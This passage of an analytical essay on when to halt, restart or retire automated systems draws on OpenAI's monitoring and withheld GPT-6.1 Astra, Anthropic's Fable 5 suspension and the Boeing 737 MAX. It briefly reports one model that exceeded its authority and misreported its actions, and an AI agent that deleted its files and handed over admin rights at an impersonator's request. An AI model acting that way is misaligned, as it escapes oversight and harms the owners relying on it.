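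Its weakness is that it is slow. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a problem, so an agent could continue for up to an hour before anyone has to stop it. Carlucci and colleagues warned about this kind of delay. For models in public use, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a faster method, in which monitoring software automatically stops actions that may be unauthorised. The company admits that this will sometimes interrupt legitimate work. ChatGPT users may be able to review the action and continue, but for developers using OpenAI's API, the task stops.

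OpenAI did not release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public. According to Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, which tested whether it stayed within its authority and whether it accurately reported its actions. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) calls the decision a delay, whereas AFP's *OpenAI cancels release of newest model due to safety concerns* (2026) reports that the company confirmed it would not release the model.

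These decisions are evidence that a developer will sometimes give up time and revenue for safety without being ordered to. They are weaker evidence about systems that meet their specification. OpenAI's first pauses followed a break-in that another company discovered, and GPT-6.1 Astra had failed its tests. Neither case involved withdrawing a product that customers liked and that met its launch criteria. OpenAI faced that choice with GPT-4o in 2025 and went back only one version.

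OpenAI also set the danger levels itself, ran the evaluations, decided that its new safeguards were sufficient and restarted the training. It may have been right each time, but no outsider had to agree. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that days before OpenAI disclosed its training pause, Anthropic, its main competitor, had insisted that its own safety measures were solid enough that it did not need to slow down. The two companies' safeguards may have differed, but customers and regulators could not easily check, and both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public.

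### Public authority and operator discretion

The argument for leaving the decision to operators is that they have the data and can act quickly. They also know what the fallback can handle, and they can act on a suspicion. A regulator that acted on a suspicion might lose in court, as the US government did in *Hornbeck v. Salazar*. Officials can also misuse a power to stop systems or apply it clumsily, which was Anthropic's complaint when a government order led it to withdraw Claude Fable 5.

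The argument against operator discretion rests on incentives. If a wrongful halt costs 1 and a missed one 9, the cost rule sets the threshold at a 10% probability of harm. An operator that bears only 1 of the 9 itself would wait for 50%. A fine for failing to stop could close the gap if the operator expected to pay 8 on average. If the authorities discovered only one missed halt in four, the fine would have to be

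8 ÷ 0.25 = 32,

or 32 times the cost of a wrongful halt. Few regulators impose fines on that scale, so an authority also needs the power to order a halt directly.

A developer that pauses its system alone may lose customers to a rival whose model has the same fault. An authority can order both to stop, so neither loses customers to the other and each is more willing to accept a halt. A developer cannot order its rival to stop, and an agreement between competitors to pause together could break competition law.

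Private organisations, including platforms and cloud providers, were responsible for 110 of the 241 stops in Perez's data, and public bodies for 99. Each group stopped systems that the other had left running, which is a reason to keep both groups' powers to stop a system and to specify which comes first.

The operator should have the first duty to stop the system, not just the power to do so, because it can act soonest. Its approval documents should name the person who must stop the system and specify the evidence that obliges them to do so. OpenAI's 30-minute rule shows that a company can write such a duty. A regulator should receive these documents too, so that it can compare what the operator promised with what it did.

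The public authority would then issue orders when operators fail to act or when several operators share a harm. Perez proposes emergency orders that identify the activity to be stopped, spare other users as far as possible, give reasons and expire after a short period unless the authority shows they are still necessary. Affected companies could get a prompt review. American environmental law already gives the regulator a similar power to issue its own emergency order for up to 60 days when going to court first would be impractical. A time limit matters most for compliant systems, because their operators have broken no rule and have the strongest claim to a full hearing. It lets an authority act on early evidence but requires better evidence soon if the order is to stay in force.

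People outside both institutions need a way to start the process. The AI Act lets anyone who believes an operator has broken it complain to the national authority, which must take the complaint into account. That does not help an applicant harmed by a model that complies with it. A better rule would require the authority to investigate once a certain number of people had reported similar harm, even if they could not point to a violation.

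Only a few identifiable people should be able to order a halt. Perez describes an AI agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator rights because a stranger had changed his display name to match its owner's. Letting many people raise an alarm risks some wasted investigations, but if many people can stop the system, the operator also has to check that each order is genuine.

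## When a halted system may run again

Whoever halts a system eventually has to decide whether to switch it back on. The law offers little help, since Perez found no binding AI rule that fully sets out when a stopped system may resume. A careful restart has five steps, which the invented welfare office can illustrate:

1. Find the cause. The office reads the wrongly flagged files and discovers that the model treats a recent change of address as a sign of fraud.
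2. Change the system or the specification. Engineers remove the address feature, and the office adds a limit on wrong flags among people who have just moved.
3. Test for the failure that the first tests missed. The office runs the new model on past applications from people who had moved. It runs the old model on them too, because a test that the old model passes can't detect the fault.
4. Return in stages. For a month the model flags applications, but nobody acts on the flags. The office then uses the model for one application in 20, and later for all of them.
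5. Watch with a stricter trigger. In the first months, the office halts the model again after fewer wrong flags than it once tolerated.

### Why the bar for restarting may be higher

The cost rule for halting also applies to restarting. An operator that halts a system when the probability of harm rises above 10% should restart it when the probability falls below 10%. In practice, the restart threshold should often be lower, perhaps 5%, because by then the fallback is running and people have adapted to it. A failed restart also forces staff and users to switch systems twice, and an operator that restarted at 9% and halted at 11% might keep turning the system on and off.

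The operator also needs new evidence, because it now knows that a harmful system can pass the original tests. In the earlier example, four serious events in 10,000 uses raised the probability of harm to 38%. To lower that to 5%, the operator needs evidence that is about 11 times as likely if the repair worked as if it failed. At the rates assumed there, about 6,000 uses without a serious event would be enough. But if the repair had failed, those 6,000 uses would cause about three serious events, so it is better to start by having staff check the output without acting on it.

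In the same example, suppose the operator begins limited use, which exposes few people, while the probability of harm is still 20%. The new trigger should then be stricter, halting the system again after two serious events in 10,000 uses instead of the three it would have taken at 5%.

The standard for restarting a system can also be too high. A halted system produces no evidence from use, so an operator that demands proof of safety may never restart it. The fallback may also become harder to sustain. If a hospital's nurses have worked double shifts for a month to cover for a halted system, the halt does more harm with each further week, which is a reason to lower the standard.

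### How the Boeing 737 MAX crashed

The Boeing 737 MAX's return to service is one of the most thoroughly documented restarts of an automated system, though its flight computer used fixed rules, not AI. The plane's engines were larger than the previous 737's and sat higher and further forward. In a few unusual manoeuvres, such as an approach to a stall, this made the control column feel lighter than US rules allow.

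Boeing's remedy was a function called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which it added to make the aircraft meet its specification. According to a review by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA, 2020), MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down and make the control column feel heavier. It operated only when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted and at a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air).

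The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. If that sensor wrongly reported a high angle, MCAS pushed the nose down in level flight. One command could move the stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees, which took about nine seconds. A pilot could counter it with a switch on the control wheel, but when the pilot released the switch, MCAS reset and issued another command five seconds later. Each command added to the last, until pulling on the column could no longer hold the nose up.

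Lion Air Flight 610 crashed near Jakarta on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. A repair shop had miscalibrated the plane's angle-of-attack sensor, and nobody had noticed. MCAS, the plane's flight-control software, responded to the sensor's false reading as Boeing had designed it to.

Sources disagree on whether the design was compliant. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, describes a review that Boeing presented to the FAA that December. Boeing admitted that one of its safety assessments had not analysed a false reading from a single sensor, but concluded that it had broken no rule. The FAA's examination also found no violation. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Original 737 Max Design Non-compliances with 14 CFR Part 25* argues that the design did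 not comply, citing a rule that an aircraft must remain safe to fly after any single failure without requiring exceptional skill from the pilots. After two crashes, that reading seems hard to refute. The aircraft still counts as compliant here, because it met the specification as the FAA had applied it when approving the design.

### From the first crash to the grounding

After the first crash, the FAA chose to have the aircraft repaired rather than halt flights. On 7 November it ordered crews to follow a revised procedure for unwanted stabilizer movement while Boeing worked on new software. In December, FAA analysts estimated that without the new software the fleet would have more than 15 fatal crashes over about 30 years. They expected the software by July 2019, and the FAA let the aircraft keep flying in the meantime.

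A rough calculation shows why that may have looked acceptable. The analysts assumed an eventual fleet of 4,800 aircraft, which gives

4,800 × 30 ÷ 15 = 9,600 aircraft-years per crash.

The fleet had fewer than 400 aircraft in early 2019. They would fly about 260 aircraft-years over the eight months to July, so the risk of a crash in that time was about 3%.

But the estimate assumed that only one pilot in 100 would respond wrongly. If half had done so, the expected number of crashes by July would have been more than one. In December the FAA knew of two crews that had faced the fault, on consecutive flights of the same Lion Air aircraft. The first crew switched off the stabilizer's motor and landed safely, and the second crashed. Two crews are a tiny sample, and investigators examined them only because one had crashed, but one failure in two was hard to reconcile with a failure rate of 1%.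 One of Boeing's test pilots had also reacted too slowly in a simulator, and the House committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA.

On 10 March 2019 Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, a Boeing 737 MAX, crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board. Within two days, authorities in China, Australia, Britain, France, Germany and several other countries had grounded the 737 MAX. On the evening of 12 March the FAA saw "no basis to order grounding the aircraft". The next day it compared satellite data from the flight with data from the earlier Lion Air crash and found them similar. A part from the wreckage also showed that the flaps had been retracted, so MCAS could have been active. The FAA grounded the fleet that afternoon because of a "potential causal link".

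The other regulators were right to act sooner, on less evidence. Two crashes of a new model within five months, both shortly after take-off, made a shared fault likely enough to justify grounding fewer than 400 aircraft. Regulators did not need to prove the cause first. Ethiopia's investigators had not published their final report when the US lifted its grounding 20 months later.

### What the regulators required

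The FAA listed seven problems for Boeing and the airlines to fix:

| Problem | Change |
|---|---|
| MCAS relied on one sensor | It compares both and switches off for the rest of the flight if they differ too much |
| It could act repeatedly | It acts once each time the angle becomes high |
| Its commands could add up | A limit leaves pilots enough control with the column alone |
| Crews could not manage the effects | Eight new or revised procedures, and extra training |
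| A warning that the sensors disagreed worked only with an optional gauge | The warning works on every aircraft |
| A very rare computer fault required a quick reaction from the pilots | A cross-check between the two flight computers stops the faulty command |
| Nobody caught the miscalibrated sensor | An extra check after sensor repairs, and a test of both sensors on every aircraft before it returned |

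Airlines could not switch MCAS off permanently because the FAA insisted that the aircraft needed MCAS or something comparable to meet the agency's handling rules, and Boeing had not proposed a substitute.

The FAA normally lets Boeing's staff make some of the decisions about whether a design complies with regulations, but it made all of them itself for the changes to the 737 MAX. A board of experts who were not involved in the original certification reviewed Boeing's proposals. The FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2020) lists the other steps, including tests of simulated failures, workload tests with crews from four airlines, software audits and a week of certification flights. Regulators from Brazil, Canada and the EU helped evaluate the training, and the public could comment on the planned changes. The FAA's administrator also flew the aircraft for two hours, but that was far too short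 to reveal a rare failure.

The FAA lifted its order on 18 November 2020, but airlines had to modify each aircraft and train pilots before flying it again. FAA staff also inspected each newly built aircraft. According to Flying, victims' families and the consumer advocate Ralph Nader criticised the FAA's review and alleged that the agency was too close to Boeing.

The European regulator, EASA, ran its own flight tests. Business Traveler USA's *Regulators Clear 737 Max for Return to Europe's Skies* lists EASA's four conditions for the aircraft's return. The first was that investigators understood the two accidents well enough. In its *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021), EASA committed to following the aircraft closely and analysing any problems in operation. Lincoln Daily News' *U.S. ends Boeing 737 MAX flight ban after crash probes* (2020) reports that Boeing planned a room staffed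 around the clock to monitor every MAX flight.

### Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, Anthropic withdrew two AI models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for 19 days. Both were the same underlying model. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June with strong safeguards, and Mythos 5 to a few trusted partners with fewer safeguards. Three days later, the US government barred foreign nationals from using either, and Anthropic withdrew both from everyone.

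The US government ordered the suspension of Fable 5 because of a demonstrated way round its safeguards, found by researchers at Amazon, rather than recorded harm in use. Anthropic argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that withdrawing models over such findings would essentially stop releases of new frontier models across the industry. Anthropic also found in its own tests that less capable models already on the market could do what Fable 5 had done in the demonstration. If so, the halt protected people from very little. But the company had an obvious interest in that conclusion, and the government did not publish its directive, so outsiders can't compare the two sides' evidence.

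Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how the company trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers, to block the reported technique. Government researchers tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, judged both extraordinarily strong. The government approved access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July.

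The classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and Anthropic expects the remaining answers to be too vague to help an attacker. That matters because attackers can try again. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, someone who made 100 attempts would succeed at least once with a probability of

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63%.

The classifier also blocks more harmless programming requests than before. Anthropic promised to refine it. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that the company adjusted its safety interventions when it released Fable 5.1 in September.

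It was reasonable to set a much lower bar here than for the 737 MAX, because nobody had died and the demonstrated ability was apparently available elsewhere. But the public had no published standard for judging either the halt or the return. Anthropic has since proposed one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The standard would score a bypass by how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps, how easily someone can turn it into an attack and how easily others can find it. A government could use these scores to decide when to halt a model and when to let it return, but it should not leave the scoring to the developers.

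### Adding the failure to the specification

After a failure, developers usually add a requirement to the specification to rule it out, as OpenAI did when it promised tests for sycophancy after the GPT-4o update. The new requirement prevents a repeat if the test is good. The risk of other harm depends on how many causes remain undiscovered.

The statisticians I. J. Good and Alan Turing devised a way to estimate this. Sort the known cases by cause and count the causes that appear only once. Then

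share of cases due to unseen causes ≈ causes seen once ÷ all cases.

Suppose the welfare office sorts 40 wrongly stopped payments by cause. A change of address explains 34, and the other six each have a different cause. About 6 ÷ 40 = 15% of future cases would then come from causes the office has never seen. Since the address problem accounts for 85% of the cases, fixing it alone would leave about 15% of the old harm, from the six known causes and the unseen ones together.

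 Fixing the six one-off causes as well would hardly reduce that figure, since each accounts for so few cases.

The estimate needs many cases. The two 737 MAX crashes had the same cause, so the formula puts the share from unseen causes at zero, which is not credible. The FAA looked beyond the crashes, widening its review from MCAS to related systems, and found the rare computer fault in the table above. The wider review also dealt with electrical wires that ran too close together, which Boeing had asked to leave in place. The repair caused a further problem in January 2020, when the new software prevented a test aircraft's flight computers from starting, although the software had worked in simulators.

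Even the FAA's return-to-service review did not prevent the next serious failure, because it concentrated on design and the fault was in production. On 5 January 2024 a panel blew out of a 737 MAX 9 over Oregon with 177 people on board, eight of whom suffered minor injuries. Four bolts were missing, CBS News reports. NTSB's *Boeing's Inadequate 'Training, Guidance and Oversight' Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout* (2025) attributes the blowout to Boeing's failure to train, guide and supervise its factory workers. No requirement about MCAS could have caught the missing bolts. There had been a warning during the grounding, when Boeing found rags, tools and other debris in about half of the undelivered aircraft it inspected.

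### What else can justify a restart

Some changes protect people from failures that nobody has foreseen, and such a change is often a better reason to restart a system than another passed test. The new limit on MCAS leaves the pilots in control whatever causes a false command. The welfare office could protect applicants similarly by continuing all payments during an investigation. A wrong flag would then do them far less harm, whether it came from a change of address or a cause nobody had thought of.

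The operator can also pay independent testers to look for new faults. If they keep finding serious ones at the same rate, the system isn't ready. A faster way to halt the system helps too, because it reduces the harm an undiscovered fault can do.

A halted system can sometimes run again without repair. A hospital that paused its sepsis alerts during a surge of COVID-19 could resume them once its patients resembled those it treated before the surge, provided the alerts were useful in normal times. If an investigation shows that a halt was wrongful, the operator should restart the system promptly and not invent a repair to justify the halt.

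### When to retire a system

A restart is worthwhile only if the remaining benefit exceeds the cost of the repair and the risk of another failure. Suppose the welfare model saves €200,000 a year, and repairing and testing it would cost €300,000. Suppose also that there is a 10% chance that the repaired model would still be harmful, and that it would then do €1 million of harm and save nothing. If the office could use the model for three more years, the expected gain before the cost of the repair would be

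0.9 × €600,000 − 0.1 × €1,000,000 = €440,000,

which is enough to justify the repair. With only one year left, it would be €80,000, and the office should retire the model. The money it has already spent on the model belongs in neither sum.

Retirement is also the better choice if nobody can find the cause or build a test that the faulty version fails, because the operator then can't tell whether a repair has worked. A long repair isn't worthwhile if the system has little benefit. Amsterdam never resumed Smart Check, which had hardly outperformed the city's caseworkers. Greater accuracy also doesn't resolve objections to a system's purpose, which some of Smart Check's critics raised.

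An operator should set a date for retiring a halted system if the conditions for a restart haven't been met by then. Without a deadline, the system may stay paused for years while the operator puts off training staff for the fallback, and a new manager who doesn't know why it was halted may switch it back on.
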